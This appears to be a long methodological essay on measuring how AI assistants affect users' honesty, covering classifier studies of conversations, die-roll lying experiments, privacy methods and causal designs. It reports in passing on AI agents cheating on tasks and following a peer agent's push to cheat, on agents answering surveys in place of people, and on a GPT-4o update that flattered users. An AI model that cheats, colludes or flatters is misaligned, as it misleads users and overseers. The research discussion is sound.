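Sharma and colleagues used Clio to look for what they call disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. For example, a conversation in which a user has the assistant write every message to a partner has the potential to distort the user's actions, whether or not the user later regrets sending them.

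The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out irrelevant ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

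The screening step also removed users with malicious intent, because the researchers thought an assistant should not empower them. Someone who openly asked for help defrauding an employer should not appear in the results, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often users seek help with dishonesty. Researchers could estimate this in a similar study if they kept these conversations and asked a different question about them.

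Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or sent messages it had written and then regretted it. Developers can't rely on users' ratings to detect harm that users don't notice.

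The upward trend during 2025 appeared in more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Worrying conversations also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the trend. But better models may have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and 300 others are complaints about simple failures. If a better model eliminates those failures and users no longer rate those 300 conversations, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though the number of worrying conversations is the same.

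To check the classifier, one person rated just 50 conversations on seven scales, including four for risk factors such as emotional attachment. The classifier gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The conversations came from English-language user feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. They do not report the classifier's sensitivity or false-positive rate, so readers cannot correct the published figures for its errors.

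The classifier found a severe potential to distort reality in 0.076% of conversations, so it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.076% of the conversations without that potential. But if it wrongly flagged 0.05% of them, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have found many more cases in which users had adopted false beliefs. That is good evidence that the false-positive rate is low, but it does not show that most of the flags are right. The method also misses cases, because the screening step dropped about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on some scale. The researchers say that their figures are not precise estimates.

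### Rates per user, message and conversation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates for signs of mental health problems and of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. The table compares them with the rates from Claude.

| What the developer counted | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
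| ChatGPT: explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| ChatGPT: explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages |
| ChatGPT: heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
| Claude: severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| Claude: signs that the user adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% of conversations |
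| Claude: signs of actions against the user's own values | 0.018% of conversations |

These figures do not show which product is safer, because they measure different things in different units. Even for ChatGPT alone, the rate of emotional attachment is five times higher per weekly user than per message. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.15% of them would be 1.2 million people.

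OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable because it expects to change its definitions and methods. But the announcement gives no classifier error rates or confidence intervals, so outsiders could not tell whether a later change was larger than the measurement error.

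Human labels are also imperfect. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Reviewers might disagree just as often about whether a user who asks to "make this receipt look better" wants to deceive anyone. A developer should have several people label the same conversations and report how often they agree.

### Later reports on how people use Claude

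Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users sought advice on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of a million conversations, and it measured how often Claude flattered people on different topics. These figures help to show how many people might be exposed to the kind of flattery that changed participants' judgements in experiments, but they do not measure what users did afterwards.

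In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), Anthropic describes serious cases of misuse and tries to judge how much harm AI added in each. Neither a collection of cases nor a count of enforcement actions gives a rate of harm. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, but such numbers depend on how hard a company looks for violations and on which users appeal.

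Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The studies used Clio, a tool Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, to examine how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. The Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. This makes an assistant's influence on honesty more important, but none of the teams set out to measure that influence.

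The pilot also showed that the wording of a question can easily lead a model to report harm that isn't there. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. If researchers asked, "In what way is this user being dishonest?", the model might label a cheerful cover letter as exaggeration. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations. Clio's instructions add to the problem because they slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour.

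### Protecting users in the published totals

Clio protects privacy with several imperfect safeguards rather than a mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical conversations and found that private details could still leak. Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical, and privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users in the pilot's results without success. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test a capable enough attacker.

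Google's Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues introduced in *Urania* (2025), instead uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. As *SHIP* (2026) explains, a model first extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation. The system groups the conversations, adds random noise to each group's keyword counts, and uses the noisy counts to choose common keywords. A model then describes the group from those keywords. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which reports on requests to Google's image tools, the protection does not depend on a model's success at removing private details. In Urania's tests, evaluators preferred its descriptions to those from a system without differential privacy.

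For common acts, the noise added to protect privacy would barely affect an estimate of harm. Suppose a developer counts at most 20 conversations per user and publishes a total with an $\varepsilon$ of 1. The standard method would typically change the total by about 28. The new assistant's writing style added 500 false flags in the example with a million conversations, so the classifier would cause much more error than the privacy protection.

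Comparisons between groups are harder. *SHIP* states that most existing private methods publish a separate count for each attribute. Separate counts for assistant version and request type would not show whether one version received more requests for false claims. A developer that wanted to compare versions would have to plan for a combined count from the start.

### What happens outside the log

A log can show that a user asked for a fake dinner receipt, that the assistant made one and that the user said the dinner never took place, but not whether the user submitted the receipt. If the user never mentions whether the dinner took place, labelling the log by hand can't settle that either, because the reviewer has only the text that the classifier was given.

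Logs also cannot show how often users would have acted dishonestly without the assistant. A user who asks for a fake receipt may already have been making fake receipts in an image editor.

Users can also take their requests to another product. Suppose that in 1,000 of every million conversations, the user asks for a fake receipt. The developer makes its assistant refuse, and 400 of these users go elsewhere with their requests. The rate in the developer's logs falls from 0.10% to about 0.06%, but there may be just as many fake receipts as before.

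Some of the most relevant conversations never enter the sample. Clio's published results and the three studies in Anthropic's pilot all exclude business accounts. They would therefore miss an employee who wrote a false expense claim with the company's assistant, though they could include one who used a personal account.

Developers usually hold the conversations, choose or approve the definitions, run the classifier and decide what to publish. Anthropic's pilot gave outside researchers more freedom than usual by letting them choose their own questions and publish unflattering results. Its privacy rules explicitly allow such findings, and give the hypothetical example of many users asking how to cheat on their partners. Even so, Anthropic staff reviewed every group description before sharing it, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, with a reason each time. Anthropic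 says it withheld details of how users got around its safeguards, but not of what they were trying to do.

The researchers never saw the Claude conversations they studied. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. They could not have read a sample of 2,000 flagged conversations to check whether a new model's writing style was causing false alarms.

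## Whether a shift in reports is a shift in ethics

Suppose a developer overcomes these measurement problems. Before launching an assistant, it asks a sample of future users to roll a die in private and report the result, with a prize for a six, and estimates a lying rate of 30%. A year after the launch, it repeats the test and estimates 45%. The samples are too large for chance to explain the rise, but it may not mean that anyone has become more willing to lie. Lying may have become easier, users may feel less watched, machines may have filled in some of the answers, or different people may be using the product.

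### Opportunity or inclination

After a year, users are in the habit of using the assistant and have it at hand when they report the roll. An experiment can separate the effect of the habit from the effect of having the assistant at hand by assigning each at random. For a month, half the participants use the assistant for everyday tasks and the other half do without it. Then everyone rolls a die in private. Within each half, some people type the result into a plain form and the rest can have the assistant fill it in. The table shows the lying rates four explanations might predict.

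| Explanation | No AI at any time | AI at the test only | AI beforehand only | AI both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity only | 30% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Inclination only | 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Some of each | 30% | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| Practice at cheating with AI | 30% | 35% | 30% | 45% |

The developer's rise from 30% to 45% appears in every row, so comparing people who never had AI with people who had it both times cannot separate the explanations. The inclination effect is the difference between the two groups that report without AI. The opportunity effect is the difference that AI at the test makes to people who had not used it beforehand. If the truth is "some of each", the inclination effect is 35 − 30, or 5 percentage points, and the opportunity effect is 40 − 30, or 10 points.

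A month of using an AI assistant might teach people how to get a false report out of it, yet leave them as honest as before when they work without it. In that case, a researcher who tested everyone with the assistant available would find that earlier use raised lying by 10 points, and might mistake a learned skill for a moral decline.

Detecting a 5-point inclination effect again takes about 2,200 people per group. A 5-point effect of practice takes about 4,400 per group, because its estimate includes the chance errors of all four groups rather than two.

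The researcher also has to decide who has AI at the test, because people who have used it choose it more often. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who had to do their first tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, while people who had to start without it chose it for 27.7%. Suppose that reporting with AI raises anyone's lying rate from 30% to 50%, and that earlier use changes nobody's willingness to lie. If participants chose AI at those rates, the lying rate would be 38.9% among earlier users and 35.5% among the others, and the 3.4-point gap would look like an inclination effect.

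Earlier use may also make people less careful. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports both effects in its title, based on experiments with short cognitive exercises. If a month with the assistant led one person in ten to click "yes" or "no" at random, the estimated lying rate would rise from 30% to 31% with a die that pays on a six, but fall from 30% to 27% with a coin. A real increase in willingness to lie should raise both estimates, so giving half of each group a coin would help distinguish it from carelessness.

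### Being watched

The second rival explanation is that people lie more when they think nobody can find out the truth. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), the largest summary of the evidence, combined 558 experiments with 44,050 choices. Some used die rolls, and others used matrix tasks, in which people are paid for each pair of numbers adding up to ten that they say they found. In some of these experiments, the researchers could trace each person's true result. The share of liars in those experiments was 36 percentage points lower (interval roughly 14 to 58), and the average exaggeration, as a share of the largest possible one, was 6 points lower (interval about 0 to 12).

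The evidence behind the 36-point figure is limited. For matrix tasks, Gerlach and colleagues could calculate the share of liars only if the researchers had traced each person's result, so these tasks can't be used to compare traced and untraced results. The figure must therefore come from the die-roll experiments. Only 4% of those, or about five, traced the rolls, and these few may have differed from the rest in other ways.

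*Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), points out that the share of liars is also a noisy measure. In one experiment, 60 students each flipped four coins and earned a euro for every tail they reported. By chance, about four of them should have had no tails. Nobody reported zero tails, so the meta-analysis counted all 60 as liars. But if only half the students were willing to lie, there would still be a 15% chance that nobody reported zero.

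Randomized experiments are better evidence. Abeler and colleagues had 288 people draw a number from one to ten, from a real envelope or on a computer that recorded the draw. Those who drew from the real envelope wrote their number on a payment sheet. Those who drew on the computer took that many pound coins from an envelope on their desk and left without meeting the experimenter, so nobody could link a name to a report. The computer group still claimed much less than the group that drew from the real envelope.

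That experiment left people to work out that someone could check the draw, but Crede and von Bieberstein, in *Reputation and lying aversion in the die roll paradigm*, told one group directly. At Paderborn University, 56 people rolled a real die in private and 84 rolled one on a computer. The computer group read in their instructions that the computer would store the result but that nobody would check it before paying. Of those with the real die, 35.7% claimed the top payoff, compared with 14.3% of those with the computer, a difference of about 21 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 36. The stored rolls showed that 78 of the 84 had reported truthfully. Three others had reported too much and three too little, and two of the three who reported too little had entered their second roll, probably by mistake.

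The experiment was small, and everyone in a session used the same kind of die. But the result is striking because the record could not affect anyone's pay. Crede and von Bieberstein suggest that people either wanted to look honest or feared later consequences, such as not being invited to future experiments.

How honestly people report seems to depend more on whether someone could learn the truth than on whether the report has a name on it. *Observability and lying* (Fries, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) found that people cheated less when the experimenter could see more of the random draw, but that making their reports more anonymous did not change the average report.

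There is good reason to expect users to behave differently if they think an assistant keeps records. Someone who lies on a paper expense form leaves a record only of the false claim. Someone who tells an assistant, "I ate alone, but put down that a client was there," also leaves a record of the truth, often in an account under their own name. They may worry that an employer or the developer will read it. A cautious user could ask for an honest draft and change it after the chat. The logs would then show fewer false claims, but the employer would receive as many as before.

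The rise in lying that the developer found could therefore come from a new privacy setting. If the assistant began promising to delete chats immediately, users who already wanted to lie might feel free to do so. To test this, the developer could randomly assign users of both the old and new versions to have their chats deleted or stored, and tell them which. If the two versions had equal rates of lying under the same storage rule, but the rate was 30% with storage and 45% with deletion, the rule would be the cause. In *Honesty & Observability*, Lopez (2024) registered a more finely graded die-roll experiment, which varies the probability that the experimenter sees the true roll.

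Anything users are told about storage would have to be true, both for ethical reasons and because deception may affect the results. Gerlach and colleagues found that exaggeration was 8 points lower in experiments that misled participants, perhaps because participants suspected that someone was secretly watching. This finding is also a correlation, and it came mostly from games in which people sent messages to a partner who did not exist.

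### Answers made by machines

A die-roll test assumes that a person rolled a die. In an online study, the participant may instead have an AI answer the questions, and the extra sixes reported may then reflect the AI's behavior more than the participant's.

How often participants use AI to answer surveys depends on where researchers recruit them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 people and found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had noticed AI-generated ones. Only five of the 44 had used automated detectors.

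Xu and Malkin saw no participants using browser agents, which are AI systems that can complete a whole survey on their own, but such agents are hard to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors on three real surveys. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout. Combining traces of the agents' behaviour across the survey worked better than any existing detector. A die-roll report is a single digit, so it offers much less to examine.

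An agent's answers can distort the result in two ways. First, the agent may cheat, and models differ widely in how often they do. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents worked on tasks in which they could cheat. Two Claude models never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini did so nearly every time. These tasks were not surveys, so the rates may not carry over, but a similar gap between models could change a survey's result. Suppose that 30% of participants would lie when taking the test themselves, and that agents complete 10% of the tests. The measured lying rate would be 27% if the agents never cheat and 37% if they always do. The rate could therefore rise by 10 points just because participants had switched to a different company's model.

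Agents also respond to what they read. DeepSeek's agents cheated 78.3% of the time when another agent working with them stayed silent, 98.3% when it sent a message in favour of cheating, and 45.0% when it sent an honest one. If such agents completed a tenth of the tests in an experiment on honest advice, the advice could appear to reduce lying by about 3 points even if it had no effect on people.

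The second problem is that even an honest agent may not produce fair rolls. Unless it runs a program that draws random numbers, a language model generates a number the way it generates any other word, and nothing makes the six numbers equally likely. If 20% of people in an honest group ask a model to roll for them, and it answers "six" 5% of the time, the group's estimated lying rate is about −3%. If an update makes the model answer "six" 40% of the time, the estimate rises to about 6%. The usual formula gives these wrong estimates because it assumes that one in six honest reports is a six.

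To help detect this, researchers could ask everyone to report one unpaid roll before mentioning a prize. Nobody would have a reason to lie, so any surplus of sixes would have to come from invented answers or a faulty die. Researchers could then use the share of sixes in these rolls as the honest baseline. This would correct for a tendency to report some numbers more often than others, but not for agents that cheat when there is a prize.

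Removing suspected AI answers is riskier in the two-by-two experiment, because people who have spent a month with an assistant are more likely to use one at the test. The researchers would remove more people from that group, and perhaps different kinds of people. The safest way to test people without AI is to have them leave their phones at the door and roll a real die in a supervised room. The supervisor can stay far enough away not to see the roll.

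### Changed composition

The lying rate can also rise without anyone changing, if less honest people become a larger share of users. Ao and Wu show how an AI built to behave well could cause such a shift. In their model, strangers meet in pairs and each chooses to cooperate or defect. In their numerical example, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and if only one person cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Selfish people care only about these earnings and always defect. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, and cooperate if they think there is at least an even chance that the other person will.

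Nobody can see which type a stranger is. Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. The conditional cooperators know they are too few for cooperation to be worth the risk, so everyone defects and earns 1.

Now a "moral AI" becomes available. It acts on its user's behalf and can only cooperate, and the other side can see who is using it. A conditional cooperator who meets one of its users can therefore cooperate safely. With these numbers, 60% of conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. Selfish people don't, because it would stop them from defecting. The average earnings are then:

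| Person | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with the moral AI | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperator without it | 1.4 |
| Selfish person | 1.8 |

The moral AI raised the share of cooperative choices from zero to about 23%. Its users earn no more than before, but they are content because they value cooperation itself. Selfish people gain most, since they can exploit anyone who has given up the option to defect.

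Ao and Wu assume that the type that earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from a third towards a sixth. As it falls, fewer of them find the moral AI worthwhile, until nobody uses it and everyone defects again. The mix of types changes, but each person's preferences stay fixed throughout. A researcher who measured only conduct would see cooperation appear and then disappear, and might wrongly conclude that people had improved and then become corrupted.

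The result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, one possible outcome is that everybody adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people then earn the same as others, and the mix of the two stops changing. Other outcomes still favour selfish people.

This is a theory without data on real users, and a population's preferences would probably take much longer than a year to change this much. An influx of less honest customers is a more likely explanation for the developer's 15-point change. In either case, testing the same people before and after would help. If the original users still lie at a rate of 30%, the change came from a different mix of users.

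People may cheat more with practice when a test is repeated, as the Zurich students who rolled twice seem to have done. In *Tracing the lines of deceit*, Leisge, Heggenberger and colleagues had 137 students trace narrow tracks with a pen in four weekly sessions and count their own errors, which experts later recounted. Among the 75 students who took part online, cheating that improved the score increased over the weeks, especially among men. The online sessions took place during the pandemic in 2021 and the classroom sessions in 2023, so the setting may not explain the difference between them. To account for practice, a comparison group should also take both tests, and the developer must check that similar people drop out of each group.

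### From die rolls to real conduct

Even if all the rival explanations fail and people really have become more willing to lie about a die roll, an employer would still want to know whether they will also claim expenses for client dinners that never happened.

People who lie in these tasks seem to break more rules elsewhere. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, recruited 279 public transport passengers in Lyon, who reported private die rolls for money. At the end, the passengers could exchange a validated ticket for a new one, which revealed who had travelled without a valid ticket. Full liars were more common among those without a valid ticket. Partial liars were most common among passengers who had a valid ticket but admitted to dodging fares occasionally. The researchers found a similar link among students, whom they deliberately overpaid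 to see who would point out the error.

Dai and colleagues also describe studies by other researchers. In India, nurses who reported higher die rolls were more likely to be absent from work. Pupils who cheated in a coin-flip task misbehaved more at school, and prisoners who cheated in such a task had committed more offences in prison. Köbis and colleagues, who could see their own participants' die rolls, cite further work linking lying about die rolls to deceptive selling.

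Not every study found a link. In economist John List's 2009 study of open-air markets, sellers' cheating in the market had little correlation with their cheating in a laboratory task without a market setting. But the study included only 17 dishonest sellers. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.48, so the study could have missed even a fairly strong link. Results from comparisons between countries are also mixed. Gerlach and colleagues note that national corruption scores predicted die-roll reports in one large study but not coin-flip reports in another. The coin-flip study offered a chocolate as the prize, which may have tempted too few people to reveal a difference.

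A single die roll is such a noisy measure of a person's honesty that the true links between lying about dice and dishonesty elsewhere are probably stronger than the measured ones. However, these links are correlations across people, and they don't show that an assistant that changes one behavior will also change the other. Tall people weigh more on average, but gaining weight does not make anyone taller. Likewise, an assistant could make its users more willing to lie about dice without making them more willing to dodge fares.

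The best clue about changes in honesty comes from fare-dodgers whom Dai and colleagues recruited just after they had paid a fine. They were more honest than other fare-dodgers in the die task, but not in a game about whether to buy a ticket for an imaginary bus. The inspectors did not choose whom to fine at random, so the fine may not have caused the difference. If it did, it reduced one kind of dishonesty but not another that was closer to the offence itself.

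Laboratory experiments may also overstate how often people lie in everyday life. After adjusting for other differences between the experiments, Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of liars was 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratory ones. A developer should therefore combine a die task with at least one real-world record, such as a random audit of expense claims, and check whether the two change together.

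### How far to trust published effects

Researchers planning such a study will look to earlier experiments to see what changes honesty and by how much, but many of those results are probably wrong. Bartoš examined 99 articles from a collection assembled by Gerlach and colleagues, and 69% of the test results in those articles were statistically significant. From the pattern among the significant results, he estimated that only 8% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, would have been significant (interval 5% to 19%). If other researchers repeated the significant studies exactly, about 38% would succeed.

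The 8% figure also limits how many of the published effects could be false. Let $D$ be the share of all studies that reach significance. Studies of an effect that does not exist reach it 5% of the time by luck, so the largest possible share of false results among the significant ones is

$$\left(\frac{1}{D}-1\right)\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}$$

With $D$ at 8.2%, this upper limit is 59%. In the worst case, 966 of every 1,000 studies would test for an effect that doesn't exist, and 48 of those would get a significant result anyway. The other 34 studies would all detect real effects, so 48 of the 82 significant results would be false. The interval for the upper limit is very wide, from 22% to 100%.

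Even when an effect is real, publishing only significant results exaggerates it. Suppose a treatment raises lying from 30% to 35%, and many teams test it by having 100 people in each of two groups flip a coin. The estimated difference in lying between the groups has a standard error of about 13.5 points, so it must exceed 26 points in either direction to be significant. Only about 7% of the teams would get a significant result. Their estimates would all be at least five times the size of the true effect, and about one in seven would show the treatment reducing lying. A developer who relied on those papers would plan a study far too small to detect the true effect.

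Bartoš also found that 11 of the 61 articles with several test results reported results too consistent to be credible. He coded all the results himself, which could have introduced bias, but replacing a quarter of them with simulated results from well-run studies did not change his conclusions.

Combining many studies does not necessarily help. Joe and colleagues noticed that the coin-flip experiment with the chocolate appeared 48 times in Gerlach and colleagues' data, once for each of three conditions in 16 countries. Counting it once would raise the average share of liars in coin-flip tasks from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues replied that they had corrected some coding errors and that the gap between coin-flip and die-roll tasks had barely changed, from 22 points to 20. They agreed that such averages describe the experiments researchers happened to run.

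These doubts apply to claims that a treatment makes people more or less honest, including claims about the effect of an assistant. They don't extend to the basic finding, repeated in hundreds of experiments, that some people lie about dice and many don't. All the articles Bartoš examined are older than today's assistants, and he advises putting more trust in large samples and very clear results. The delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues do well by this standard. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and the gap in honesty between people's own reports and the goal dial is far too large to be due to chance.

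For new research, Bartoš recommends registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. In the two-by-two experiment, the researchers would commit in advance to judging inclination only by the two groups that report without AI. Without that commitment, they could probably find some comparison in which the assistant appeared to corrupt its users, because there are four groups, two devices and several ways to exclude suspicious answers.

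## Comparing users across model versions, rollouts and bans

Even a perfect measure of lying would not show how an assistant changes its users' honesty, because people choose which products and features they use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that most signs of emotional involvement were 3 to 10 times as common when people spoke to ChatGPT aloud as when they typed. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text for four weeks, they found no clear evidence that speaking made users more emotionally involved. People who wanted emotional conversations had apparently chosen to speak. People who lie readily may likewise be more likely to choose a new version of an assistant.

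### Random assignment

A developer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each user a version. The assistant effect is then the difference between the two groups' lying rates. This works if users stay with their assigned version, if one user's version doesn't affect another user's conduct, and if the researchers measure the outcome in everyone or in equally representative samples of both groups.

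OpenAI tries a new model on a small, separate group of users before releasing it, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The test before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked at users' ratings, preferences and usage, and the results were good because people liked the new model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily. The test had no measure detailed enough to reveal the flattery, and it had no measure of honesty.

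In the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, participants received special ChatGPT accounts and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). At the end, they answered questions about loneliness, social life, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

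Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that voice users ended the trial slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. This comparison is weak because the version people were assigned also affected how long they chatted. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Someone who chatted for five minutes a day was therefore above average for text but below average for voice, so text and voice users with the same chat time may differ in other ways. A trial on honesty should compare the groups as randomly assigned, without adjusting for anything that happened afterwards.

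Participants became less lonely on average during the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season could explain the change, since everyone had a chatbot. The trial was also small for detecting lies. If it had ended with a private coin flip, comparing two chat modes with about 327 people in each would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in lying rates only if the difference was about 20 percentage points or more.

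### Encouragement

Comparing an assistant with no assistant is harder, since a developer can't make people use its product and few regular users would give it up for a month. An encouragement design randomly nudges some people towards the product, for example with a free subscription, and then compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose the offer raises the share of people who use the assistant from 40% to 60%, and the lying rate is 30.4% among those who got it and 30.0% among the rest. Only a fifth of people changed their behaviour because of the offer, so the effect on them is

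$$\frac{\text{difference in lying}}{\text{difference in use}} = \frac{0.304-0.300}{0.60-0.40} = 0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the offer puts nobody off the assistant and that it affects lying only by getting people to use it. Small violations matter a lot. If the email said "finish your expense claims in seconds", and this phrase alone raised the lying rate by 0.2 points, dividing by 0.2 would turn it into an error of a full point.

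*Generative AI in Action* (2026) applied the same logic to customer service at Alibaba. A lottery decided which workers had access to an AI assistant, but not whether they used it. The researchers estimated that using the assistant cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 5.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 35%, but made no significant difference to how often customers had to try again within three days. The key assumption is that access had no effect on workers who didn't use the assistant.

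### Rollouts

Developers and employers often introduce a new version to one group after another. Researchers can then compare the group that has just received it with a group that is still waiting:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{change in the group with the new version}) - (\text{change in the group still waiting})$$

The two groups may start with different lying rates, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the rollout. This assumption fails if, for example, a company gives the assistant first to the offices where expenses are rising fastest. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used this kind of staggered rollout to study about 5,000 customer-support workers, and estimated that an AI assistant helped them resolve around 15% more problems per hour.

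The comparison group must be users who don't have the assistant yet. Suppose an assistant raises its users' lying rate by one percentage point for every month they use it. Office A gets it in January and office B in March. During March, the rate rises from 30% to 31% in office B and from 32% to 33% in office A. If researchers use office A as the comparison because nothing new happened there in March, they will find no effect.

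### Bans and outages

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the weekly activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. As with rollouts, the comparison assumes that activity in the three countries would have followed the same trend without the ban. The researchers warn that the countries' developers may still differ in ways that bias the result.

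Many Italians also got around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that Italian searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply on the first working day of the ban. Use of Tor bridges, a hard-to-block way into an anonymity network, rose too. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds that output fell considerably but recovered quickly, and attributes the recovery to people regaining access.

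Evasion of Italy's ChatGPT ban dilutes the ban's measured effect and could also bias a study of honesty. People who evaded the ban may be more willing to break other rules, so those who kept using ChatGPT could be less honest on average than its users before the ban. To avoid this bias, researchers would need to compare all Italians with all French people, whether or not they still used ChatGPT.

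A ban can reveal an opportunity effect, because false expense claims should fall as soon as people lose access to the assistant. An inclination effect would probably outlast a four-week ban, so the assistant could still have made people less honest even if false claims stayed level.

Outages provide shorter tests of the same kind. The accounting researchers Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in shares fell while ChatGPT was down. Their method assumes that the timing of outages is unrelated to anything else that affects trading. That is plausible for random equipment failures, but heavy demand can also cause outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that incidents with generative AI at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 came out, and links the rise to the millions of new users. If assistants fail most often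 at the end of the month, when many people are filing expenses, then claims made during outages will differ from other claims even if losing the assistant has no effect on honesty.

People can also wait for an outage to end. An employee who needs a fake receipt at noon may make it at four, when the service is back. False claims would then fall during the outage and rise afterwards, so researchers should count claims over the whole week.

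### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The flattering version of GPT-4o looks like a natural experiment. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

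A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed on those days, but the flattering model was available mostly over a weekend near the end of a month, and employees file different numbers and kinds of expense claims then. Researchers could subtract the usual end-of-month change, or the change among people who used other assistants. But four days may be too short to change anyone's habits, and no published study seems to have used the episode to measure honesty.

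Later changes were harder to study because some users could choose their model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people missed the old model that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Any later comparison of the two models' users would have been between people who had chosen GPT-4o and people who hadn't.

### Has anyone measured honesty this way?

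No published study seems to have used any of these designs to measure how a deployed assistant changes its users' honesty. Some experiments include most of the elements these designs need. Conlon and Schwardmann also randomly varied whether their chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, but only within a survey that measured immediate effects.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some decided without discussing it. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. But the experiment had only about 140 people in each role, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation. It also measured generosity after one conversation, so it doesn't show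 whether many conversations would change how much people lie.

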